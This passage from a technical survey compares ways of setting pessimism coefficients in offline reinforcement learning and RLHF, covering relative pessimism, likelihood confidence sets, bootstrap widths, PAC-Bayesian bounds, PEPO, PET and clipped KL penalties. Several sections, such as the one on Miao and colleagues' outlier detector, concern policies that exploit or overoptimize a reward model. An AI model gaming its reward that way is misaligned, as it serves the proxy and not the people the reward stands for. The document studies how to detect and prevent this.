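*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to any baseline, even one that the data don't cover. (The paper's method, ARMOR, is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name.) The adversary chooses a complete model of the environment from those whose fitting loss is within α of the best. The guarantee holds for every α above a constant times log(|𝓜|/δ), where |𝓜| is the number of models considered. This threshold doesn't depend on dataset size.

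Bhardwaj and colleagues leave the constant unspecified, but the likelihood part of their proof gives a value of 1. The ratio of a wrong model's likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds |𝓜|/δ with probability at most δ/|𝓜|. The same argument applies to preferences with a finite class of reward functions. If the logarithm of the number of functions is 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the set must include every function whose total log-likelihood is within 1,003 of the maximum. This threshold depends on the size of the class but not on the reward range.

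### A penalty in place of the confidence set

Practical methods replace the confidence set with a penalty. For each policy π, the adversary minimizes

D_r(π) + ω · E(r),

where E(r) is the amount by which r fits the data worse than the best function in the class. The learner then maximizes D_r(π), anticipating the adversary's choice. A larger ω means less pessimism, so ω plays the role of 1/η in RPO.

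Let r̂ be the adversary's choice against π̂. Then

D_r*(π̂) + ωE(r*) ≥ D_r̂(π̂) + ωE(r̂) ≥ D_r̂(π̂) ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because the adversary prefers r̂ to r*, and the last because the learner could have scored zero by choosing the baseline. So the learned policy is worse than the baseline by at most ωE(r*). With unlimited data, the true reward fits as well as any other function, so E(r*) is zero and the learned policy is no worse than the baseline for every ω ≥ 0. Cheng and colleagues prove this for sequential problems, with the Bellman error as E.

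In a finite dataset, noise can make a wrong function fit slightly better than the true one. If E is an average over n comparisons, the likelihood argument limits E(r*) to log(|𝓡|/δ)/n, where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions. With 60,000 comparisons and log(|𝓡|/δ) = 1,000, the shortfall is at most 0.017 at ω = 1 and 0.17 at ω = 10, not counting the error from estimating D_r with sampled responses. This bound has no factor exponential in the reward range because the argument never converts a difference in likelihood into a difference in reward.

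The guarantee against other covered policies is much more sensitive to ω than the guarantee against the policy that collected the data. For sequential problems, Cheng and colleagues prove that the shortfall relative to the data-collecting policy vanishes, apart from optimization error, as long as ω grows more slowly than the number of observations N. To compete with other covered policies, they set ω proportional to N^(2/3), which gives a loss of order N^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, ω is about 1,500 when N = 60,000. The bound on the shortfall relative to the data-collecting policy is then also of order N^(−1/3), or about 0.026, compared with 0.004 if ω is at most √N.

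At ω = 0, the adversary does not use the rewards in the data, and the learner can be safe only by imitating the baseline. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting there and increasing ω gradually, testing each policy in use. The guarantee makes this tuning less risky because no policy tested should be much worse than the one it replaces.

### Relative pessimism with preference data

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) applies relative pessimism to language models. An adversary chooses the reward function that minimizes the policy's average advantage over the reference policy plus ω times the negative log-likelihood of the preferences. The policy then shifts probability towards responses that score highly under this reward function, and the two steps repeat. As in DPO, a change of variables removes the separate reward model. With ω = 0, the method only imitates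 the demonstration responses, while a single round with a very large ω is equivalent to DPO.

Ji and colleagues' theorem gives the comparator claim for one value of ω, proportional to C√n, where C measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. The developer doesn't know C, so they can't use the theorem to set ω. Ji and colleagues don't state a guarantee against the reference policy for a range of ω, but the argument above would give one for their max-min problem if training solved it exactly.

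Their experiments modify that problem because they found that a large ω could make training unstable. They passed the adversary's term through a log-sigmoid and used ω = 1. Three rounds on UltraFeedback raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 60.1 to 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO. The experiments used one value of ω and one random seed, so they don't test robustness to the coefficient. They also measure benchmark accuracy rather than the reward in the theorem.

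### When the baseline guarantee fails or means little

All these proofs assume that the true reward or model belongs to the class, that the learner can represent the baseline, and that the optimization succeeds. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show how much the second assumption can matter. On one simulated task, their method improved on the data-collecting policy for values of ω from 0.01 to 10. But on eight robotic-hand datasets containing some or only human demonstrations, the learned policy was worse than the data-collecting policy even with a tuned ω. On one of these datasets, the learned policy scored 53.1 and the data-collecting policy scored 207.8. They suspect that their policy class couldn't represent the behavior in those datasets.

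In RLHF, the learner can represent the reference policy, because training starts from it. It may not be able to represent a baseline consisting of the preferred responses in a dataset, which often come from stronger models. RPO's experiments use the preferred responses as the baseline, and Ji and colleagues' experiments average over the preferred and rejected responses.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested baselines not covered by the data on 14 simulated control datasets. The learned policy was no worse than the baseline on all 14 and clearly better on five. They counted a policy as "no worse" if its confidence interval overlapped the baseline's, so a policy could be somewhat worse and still pass. They also warn that the guarantee fails if training leaves the adversary far from its optimum, and that the other hyperparameters still need tuning.

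The guarantee may be weak even when it holds. A method that always returns the baseline satisfies it, and relative pessimism can return the baseline when the confidence set is large enough. The possible improvement also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is optimal under some reward function in the set, no policy can improve on it under that function. Every policy's worst-case improvement is then at most zero, and the method may return the baseline unchanged.

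The set always contains the best-fitting reward, so this applies to a policy that simply maximizes that reward. If a developer uses such an overoptimized policy as the baseline, relative pessimism can't guarantee any improvement on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues show the same for policies from ordinary pessimism and for the method's own output, so repeating the procedure doesn't help. They conclude that the baseline defines what the learner is trying to achieve, which makes it more than a hyperparameter.

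The table lists the claims that each way of choosing the coefficient supports, provided that the assumptions of the underlying theorem hold.

| Procedure | Validity | Rate | Covered comparators | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix c at the theorem's value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the baseline has zero width |
| Tune c between 1 and a fixed limit | Yes | Yes, with a larger constant | Yes, with a larger constant | Yes, if the baseline has zero width |
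| Tune c or β on benchmarks or held-out preferences | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Train χPO on a grid, with δ/K for each β | No, since χPO may slightly overestimate a policy | Depends on the chosen β | Only the bound for the chosen β | Only the bound for the chosen β |
| Select with fresh human labels | No | Only for the selection error, 1/√N | Only candidates on the grid, in win rate | Yes, in win rate, if the observed rate exceeds 50% + r |
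| Select with a judge model | No | Only for the judge's win rate | Only candidates on the grid, by the judge's standard | Only by the judge's standard |
| Relative pessimism, confidence set above the threshold | Yes, for the improvement over the baseline | Only if the radius stays near the threshold | Only if the data also cover the baseline, with a loss that grows with the radius | Yes |
| Relative pessimism, penalty weight ω | Up to an error of ωE(r*) | Depends on ω | Proved for particular values of ω | Up to an error of ωE(r*) |

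## Can the unknown constants be computed, estimated or avoided?

Developers can compute some of the unknown constants, estimate others from data, or use a method whose theorem doesn't contain them. Each route removes at least one unknown, but most leave another number to choose.

### Confidence sets with explicit constants

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, construct a confidence set in which every constant has a value. It contains the weight vectors that explain the observed choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. Let ℓ(θ) be the negative log-likelihood, summed over n comparisons. The set consists of every permitted θ with

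ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d · log(max{e, 2eST/d}).

Here S bounds the length of the true weight vector, and T is the steepest slope ℓ can have. The features are scaled so that no feature difference is longer than 1, which makes S the largest reward gap the assumptions allow, or 2LB in the notation used for Zhu and colleagues' radius. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the slope, so T is at most n.

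The proof extends the likelihood argument for finite classes to a continuum of weight vectors. The likelihood ratio between a wrong vector and the true one has an expected value of 1, so its average over all permitted vectors exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. The proof then shrinks the permitted set towards θ̂ by a factor c. The smaller set has c^d of the original volume, which adds d · log(1/c) to the bound. Every vector in it has a log-likelihood within 2STc of θ̂'s, which adds at most another 2STc. Choosing c to balance these two terms gives the formula.

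The reward range now enters only through a logarithm. Lee and colleagues also derive an ellipsoid from this set, using the curvature of the likelihood at θ̂ instead of the worst curvature allowed under the assumptions. The next table compares the ellipsoid's radius with Zhu and colleagues' radius for the earlier example of 60,000 comparisons, 4,096 features and δ = 0.05. It uses an assumed average curvature of 0.2 per comparison in every direction, close to the maximum of 0.25.

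| LB | Zhu and colleagues, proof version | Lee and colleagues | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 106 | 5.4 | 12 |
| 5 | 5,800 | 7.1 | 20 |

The improvement is enormous when rewards vary widely, but the set is still too large to be useful. A reward gap of 5.4 raises the win rate from 50% to 99.5%.

The original likelihood set has the same problem. At LB = 3 it includes every weight vector whose average loss per comparison is within 0.42 of the best. A reward function that rates all responses equally has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, while a reward model that predicts 70% of choices correctly typically has a loss of around 0.6. The set therefore includes this equal-rating function, so relative pessimism can still return the reference policy unchanged. If the best fit has a loss of 0.60, excluding the function takes about 350,000 comparisons.

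The developer still has to assume a value for S, and the true reward must be linear in the chosen features. Lee and colleagues designed the set for online bandits, where it must remain valid as data arrive, but it also applies to a fixed dataset.

### Testing reward functions on held-out comparisons

The threshold above is large because it allows for the worst overfitting that d parameters can produce. Splitting the data makes this allowance unnecessary. In universal inference (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020), the developer fits a reward model r̂ to one half of the comparisons and keeps every reward function r whose log-likelihood on the other half is at most log(1/δ) below that of r̂. Since r̂ doesn't depend on the second half, the same likelihood-ratio argument shows that this set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ.

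The threshold contains no dimension, covering number, reward bound or universal constant, so it is the same for a neural network as for any other function class. With δ = 0.05, it is 3.0 for the total loss over the held-out half. If r̂ has an average held-out loss of 0.63 on 30,000 comparisons, the set consists of all functions in the class with an average held-out loss of at most 0.6301. The function that rates everything equally is excluded by a wide margin.

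The developer could also set η or ω by adjusting it until the adversary's loss on the second half reaches the threshold, instead of tuning it on a benchmark. The resulting score is a valid lower bound only if the adversary finds the worst function in the set, which nobody can verify for a neural network.

The class must still contain the true reward, and annotators must still follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the expected ratio may not be 1. The reward bound is also needed again for responses far from the data, because without it a flexible class contains functions that fit every comparison and give an uncompared response an arbitrarily low reward.

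A variant of the confidence set uses the data more efficiently by scoring each comparison with a model fitted only to earlier comparisons. According to Lee and colleagues, Emmenegger and colleagues found that such a set works well in experiments, but the proven bound on its size still contains the worst-case curvature. In offline preference learning, Zhan and colleagues use likelihood-based confidence sets with general reward classes. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes optimizing over these sets as computationally intractable.

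### Widths from resampling and ensembles

The bootstrap estimates the width without a formula. The developer samples the comparisons with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, refits the reward model on it, and repeats this many times. The spread of a policy's estimated value across the refits replaces Γ(π), so the developer needs neither C₀ nor the worst-case curvature.

Classical theory justifies the bootstrap in large samples for smooth estimates with a fixed number of parameters. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applies the bootstrap to offline evaluation and proves that it is consistent there. The result gives an interval for a policy fixed in advance, but pessimism needs a bound that holds for all policies at once.

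The bootstrap is least reliable for responses with few comparisons, which is where pessimism matters most. If a response won all three of its comparisons, it wins all of them in every resampled dataset, so its estimated win rate is always 100% and its bootstrap interval has zero width. A response that is only as good as the baseline has a one in eight chance of winning all three, so among thousands of such responses, hundreds would appear to win every time with no uncertainty.

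An ensemble of reward models with different random seeds has a similar weakness, since its members are trained on the same comparisons. Developers can rescale the members' disagreement until the resulting intervals are correct on held-out preferences, but this calibrates the ensemble only for responses like those in the dataset. The experiments on ensemble weights described earlier therefore tuned this scale, which acts as a multiplier c.

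*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far training has gone wrong instead of estimating a width. Its reward model compresses each response into a short internal representation. A trained policy's response is flagged as an outlier if its distance from the initial model's responses in this space is so large that it would occur less than, for example, 1% of the time under a normal distribution. In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers.

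Measuring the share of outliers requires no human labels, and Miao and colleagues propose using it to tune hyperparameters and stop training early. The developer still has to decide what share is acceptable. The measure detects unusual responses whether or not they are bad, so a policy that learned a better way of answering could also raise the share.

### Comparing estimates with Lepski's method

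Lepski's method, which Oleg Lepski introduced around 1990 to estimate functions of unknown smoothness, chooses among estimates whose noise is known but whose bias isn't. The estimates must be ordered so that the bias grows as the noise shrinks. Estimates made with capped importance weights are an example, ordered from the highest cap to the lowest.

Suppose a developer estimates one policy's win rate with four caps and builds an interval of two noise widths on each side.

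| Cap | Estimate | Noise width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.53 |

The method starts from the least biased estimate and moves down the table as long as all the intervals so far share a common point. The first three share the range from 0.54 to 0.59, but the fourth doesn't reach it, so its bias must be larger than its noise. The method therefore picks the cap of 10. The error of this estimate is within a constant factor of the best achievable sum of bias and noise, and the method doesn't need the biases as input.

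*Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) applies Lepski's method to offline evaluation. This would help a developer choose the cap when evaluating a trained policy, but it doesn't directly choose a pessimism coefficient. Lepski's method compares several estimates of the same quantity, but policies trained with different coefficients have different true values, so a difference between their estimates doesn't indicate bias.

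The method also needs valid noise widths, which brings back the original problem. If the developer used intervals of one width instead of two, the second and third intervals in the table would no longer overlap, and the method would pick the cap of 50 and an estimate of 0.62. The developer therefore still has to choose the multiplier on the width, although the method was supposed to replace tuning.

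### The slope heuristic

Birgé and Massart introduced the slope heuristic for choosing the size of a statistical model when the form of the penalty is known but the constant in front isn't. They proved it for Gaussian models in *Minimal Penalties for Gaussian Model Selection* (2007). The developer starts with a large constant and lowers it. The selected model grows slowly, then jumps to one of the largest available. The heuristic sets the constant to twice the value at which the jump occurs.

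The factor of two comes from two equal effects. In least-squares regression with noise variance σ², adding D parameters that have no real effect lowers the average training error by about σ²D/n, because the model fits the noise, and raises the expected error on new data by the same amount. A penalty of σ²D/n only cancels the false improvement in training error, so anything smaller leads to the jump. The best penalty must also account for the increased error on new data, which makes it 2σ²D/n. The developer can therefore find the best penalty by doubling the one at which the jump occurs, without knowing σ².

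A similar jump can occur with pessimism. In the earlier example, lowering c below about 0.25 switched the choice from response A (width 0.068) to response B (width 0.679). Doubling this value gives c = 0.5, which picks A.

There seems to be no version of the heuristic for offline policy learning, and the argument for doubling doesn't carry over. In regression, the jump leads to models known to be too large, but a policy with a large width isn't necessarily bad. If B's high win rate was luck, a coefficient just above the jump is already enough to reject it. If B's true win rate is 0.75, the jump marks a real improvement, and doubling the coefficient rejects it.

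The procedure would still take little effort to try when the width is easy to compute, and a jump in Γ(π̂) would at least show a developer which range of coefficients changes the policy most. But the form of Γ must be right up to a constant, and for a neural reward model the form is unknown too.

### Optimizing a bound that contains no unknowns

If every term in a lower bound on the policy's value is computable, the developer can train the policy to maximize the bound. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) does this. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the average performance of decision rules drawn from a distribution Q, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence of Q from a prior P chosen before seeing the data.

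A basic bound of this type shows how the method works. Let w be the importance weight and b the outcome of a comparison, as in the earlier estimate of a win rate against the reference policy. If we cap the weights at M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

win rate ≥ average of min(w, M) · b − M · √((KL(Q ‖ P) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Capping can only lower the estimate, so the bound still holds. The developer knows n, δ, M and P and can calculate the rest, so the penalty has no free coefficient. The developer can also try ten values of M and keep the one with the highest bound, as long as each bound uses δ/10. The developer can't choose β this way for χPO, because nobody can calculate χPO's bound.

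Under its assumptions, this approach eliminates the pessimism coefficient. Sakhi and colleagues emphasize that their method needs no hyperparameters tuned on held-out data, and it can certify an improvement over the policy that collected the data. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024), by Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, replaces the cap with a smoother correction.

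The main requirement is knowing the logging probability, which is the probability that the data-collecting policy assigned to each response. Developers know it when their own reference model generated the dataset, but not for UltraFeedback, where many responses come from proprietary models.

For language models, the bound is also likely to be too weak. With 60,000 comparisons, M = 10 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is 0.13 if KL(Q ‖ P) is 10, 0.30 if it is 100, and 0.92 if it is 1,000. The cap also lowers the estimated win rate. If a policy always gives a response with reference probability 1/100, that response should have a weight of 100. With the weight capped at 10, the policy's estimated win rate can't exceed 10% on average, however good the response is. So the bound can only certify policies close to the reference policy.

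### PEPO and the worst case over an ensemble

The guarantees for χPO and RPO need the reference or baseline policy to represent the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which avoids this assumption. PEPO splits the preferences into L disjoint subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. At generation time, each response gets a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. If one policy gives a response too high a probability by chance, the response therefore stays likely only if all the other policies also give it a high probability.

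Each policy's training loss also contains a shift λ, which reduces the reward gap needed to explain a preference. In the theory, λ adds the equivalent of two defeats to a response's record. A response that won all three of its comparisons is then treated as having won three out of five, which corrects the bootstrap's worst failure.

The theorem covers tabular problems, which have a finite number |𝒳| of prompts and |𝒜| of responses and a separate estimate for each. It sets

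L = (7/2) · log(|𝒳||𝒜|²/δ), rounded up,

and bounds the loss relative to any comparator, up to logarithmic factors and powers of R, by

√(C · e^R · |𝒳| · |𝒜|² · log(1/δ)/N).

As in the work of Zhao and colleagues, this is a loss in the KL-regularized objective. But the bound holds for every β and doesn't grow as β shrinks, so a β near zero gives the same bound on the true reward. The developer can calculate L and λ from counts and doesn't need C or the data distribution, but still needs R, because the theory limits the reward gaps that each policy can express.

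PEPO's prescription does not involve C, but its bound grows with the number of responses, |𝒜|. Ignoring constants and logarithms, PEPO's bound is smaller than χPO's bound for unknown C if |𝒜| is less than C · e^(3R). For C = 25 and R = 1, that is about 500 responses, far fewer than a language model can produce.

As the number of models L grows, each model's subset of the data shrinks, and the squared estimation error in the theorem grows like L². But with too few models, the lowest estimate isn't guaranteed to be below the truth. The best L is therefore the smallest that ensures pessimism. The next table applies the formula for L with δ = 0.05.

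| Problem | L in the theorem |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 3 responses | 19 |
| One prompt, 20 responses | 32 |
| 60,000 prompts, responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 | about 73,000 |

In the last row, the formula calls for more than 60,000 models, so a dataset of 60,000 comparisons couldn't provide even one comparison per model. Barla and colleagues got their best results with a much smaller ensemble, L = 3, in a simulated problem with 20 responses. At that size, the proof only guarantees that the probability of overestimating any particular pair is at most e^(−6/7), or about 42%.

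The printed proof also appears to have a gap. It relies on lowering both the estimated advantage of a over b and that of b over a, but in a single policy each is the negative of the other, so lowering one raises the other. If a response wins three comparisons out of four, adding the two imaginary losses makes both responses' estimated advantages zero, whereas the proof requires −1.6 for the other response. The proof also leaves the estimate arbitrary for pairs missing from a subset, which are the pairs that most need pessimism. The theorem may be repairable, since the minimum over the ensemble still adds caution, but the printed proof doesn't establish it.

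PEPO also has experimental support. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. DPO's win rate rose in the first few epochs and then fell considerably, while PEPO's leveled off as long as L, the number of models, was at least two or three.

| Base model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation loss |
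|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These results come from one random seed, and the best epoch was chosen using the same win rates. PEPO and χPO both used β = 0.1, which may not be the best value for either. In a simulation that isolates the benefit of not relying on the reference policy, the best of three responses made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference policy. χPO treated that response as uncertain and chose a worse one, while PEPO found the best response with enough data.

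Barla and colleagues treat both λ and L as hyperparameters in practice. They set λ to 0.1 for every pair instead of calculating it from counts, and saw little change when they varied it. L mattered more, and in two of the models, adding members beyond the best number lowered the win rate. L can therefore be too small or too large, like the coefficient it replaces.

Exact sampling from the worst-case policy was also slow. It generates responses from one member of the ensemble and rejects those on which the members disagree, and the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued. One alternative uses the average probability minus η times the standard deviation across the ensemble, where η is a pessimism coefficient in its most familiar form. For an ensemble of L members, the theory sets η = √(L − 1), which ensures that the result is never higher than the smallest of the L probabilities.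 For L = 3, η would be 1.4, but a tuned value of 0.1 worked better in practice.

### Training without a KL weight

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* replaces the KL penalty with pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). PET takes a trained reward model and adjusts it to minimize

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + ω · ℓ(r),

where π_r is the policy that samples n responses and keeps the one r rates highest. The first two terms lower the apparent advantage of whatever policy exploits r. The last keeps r consistent with the annotators' choices. A policy can then maximize the adjusted reward with no KL term.

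The weight ω, which *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* calls β or a "pessimistic coefficient", plays the same role as in relative pessimism. With a very large ω, fine-tuning leaves the reward model unchanged. At ω = 0, the reward model can minimize the objective by rating all responses equally, which leaves nothing to learn. So PET removes the KL weight but still takes ω as an input, which sets how strongly the adversary is held to the data.

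The number of samples n is a second control, because choosing the best of n responses produces a KL divergence from the reference of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 for n = 64. The adversary therefore only trains against policies within that distance. The theorem compares best-of-n policies with each other, under assumptions like those for RPO. It doesn't cover the policy that PPO then trains on the adjusted reward, which moves much further from the reference.

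On a summarization dataset, PET raised the best-of-n win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, also reports that the adjusted reward model shows little of the original's bias towards long responses. This is encouraging because ensemble disagreement can't detect an error that every member shares, such as a preference for length, but an adversary can correct it if a reward function without that preference also fits the data. The subtitle's claim that KL regularization isn't necessary is plausible for these tasks, though tuning may still be needed.

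### Conservative planning with two weights

Wang and Zhou also avoid constructing a confidence radius. Their method learns control tasks from preferences between pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). An adversary chooses both a reward function and a model of the environment to minimize the policy's advantage over a reference. It incurs a penalty of λ₁ times the difference between its reward gaps and the fitted ones on the data, plus λ₂ times the difference in the predicted transitions. Training a language model that treats a whole response as one action would require only λ₁.

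The theorem sets λ₁ in proportion to the comparator's coverage coefficient, C, because a reward error of one unit on the data can become an error of C units on the comparator. If λ₁ is at least C, the adversary's penalty for reward error on the data outweighs its gain from making the comparator look bad. Raising λ₁ extends this protection to more comparators, but also multiplies the statistical error in the learned policy's value. The recommended λ₂ also depends on coverage, including the coverage of policies visited during training, which nobody knows in advance. The method therefore replaces the unknown radius with coverage coefficients that are also unknown.

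The experiments used hand-set weights. The table gives the success rates of the trained policies on two simulated robot tasks, with 1,000 preferences each.

| λ₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 94.8% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 32.4% | 34.1% | 30.7% | 24.0% | 19.9% |

Wang and Zhou conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to the weights. That is fair for errors of a factor of three, especially since the results come from three seeds and vary by up to ten points. But raising λ₁ from 0.3 to 10 cuts the success rate on the second task by about two fifths. The best λ₂ was 0.03 for the first task and 0.1 for the second. In the main comparison with other methods, their method's success rates on these tasks equal the highest in the sweep. A developer with only logged preferences couldn't have found those settings,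 because measuring success requires running the policy.

Setting either weight to zero made training fail on a third task. With a zero weight, the data no longer constrain the adversary, so the learner becomes as pessimistic as possible. The failure is therefore better evidence that too much pessimism is harmful than that the penalties prevent excessive optimism, which is Wang and Zhou's interpretation.

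### A rule for clipping the KL term

Some training code clips the sampled log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the estimated KL divergence. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a value for τ. For n prompts with K responses each, they bound the sampling error in the measured objective by (1 + 2βτ)α, where

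α = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)).

Clipping also changes the objective, by at most β times the average amount by which the log-ratio exceeds τ. Raising τ increases the first error at a rate of 2βα and reduces the second at a rate of β times the fraction of responses clipped. These rates are equal when that fraction is 2α. Since β cancels, choosing τ this way requires only the sample sizes, δ and the log-ratios.

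| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Fraction to clip, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 14% |
| 100 | 1 | 59% |
| 35 or fewer | 1 | all |

In the last row, the rule sets τ to zero, which removes the KL penalty. It can do this because it minimizes the error in measuring the objective, not the loss of the learned policy, and removing the penalty also removes any error in measuring it. Tang and colleagues describe choosing τ from the same sample as a practical heuristic, because their theorems assume that τ is fixed beforehand.

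The rule doesn't set β, which controls the strength of the penalty. The bound can't be used to set β either, because for any given policy it is smallest at β = 0. The bound also includes the reward model's error relative to the true reward on its training distribution. Tang and colleagues note that preference labels typically don't reveal this error.

Clipping can make the penalty less pessimistic. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1/10,000 has a log-ratio of 9.2. Clipping at τ = 5 gives it the same penalty as a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1/148. A developer who uses the rule for τ may therefore need a larger β, and still has to tune it.
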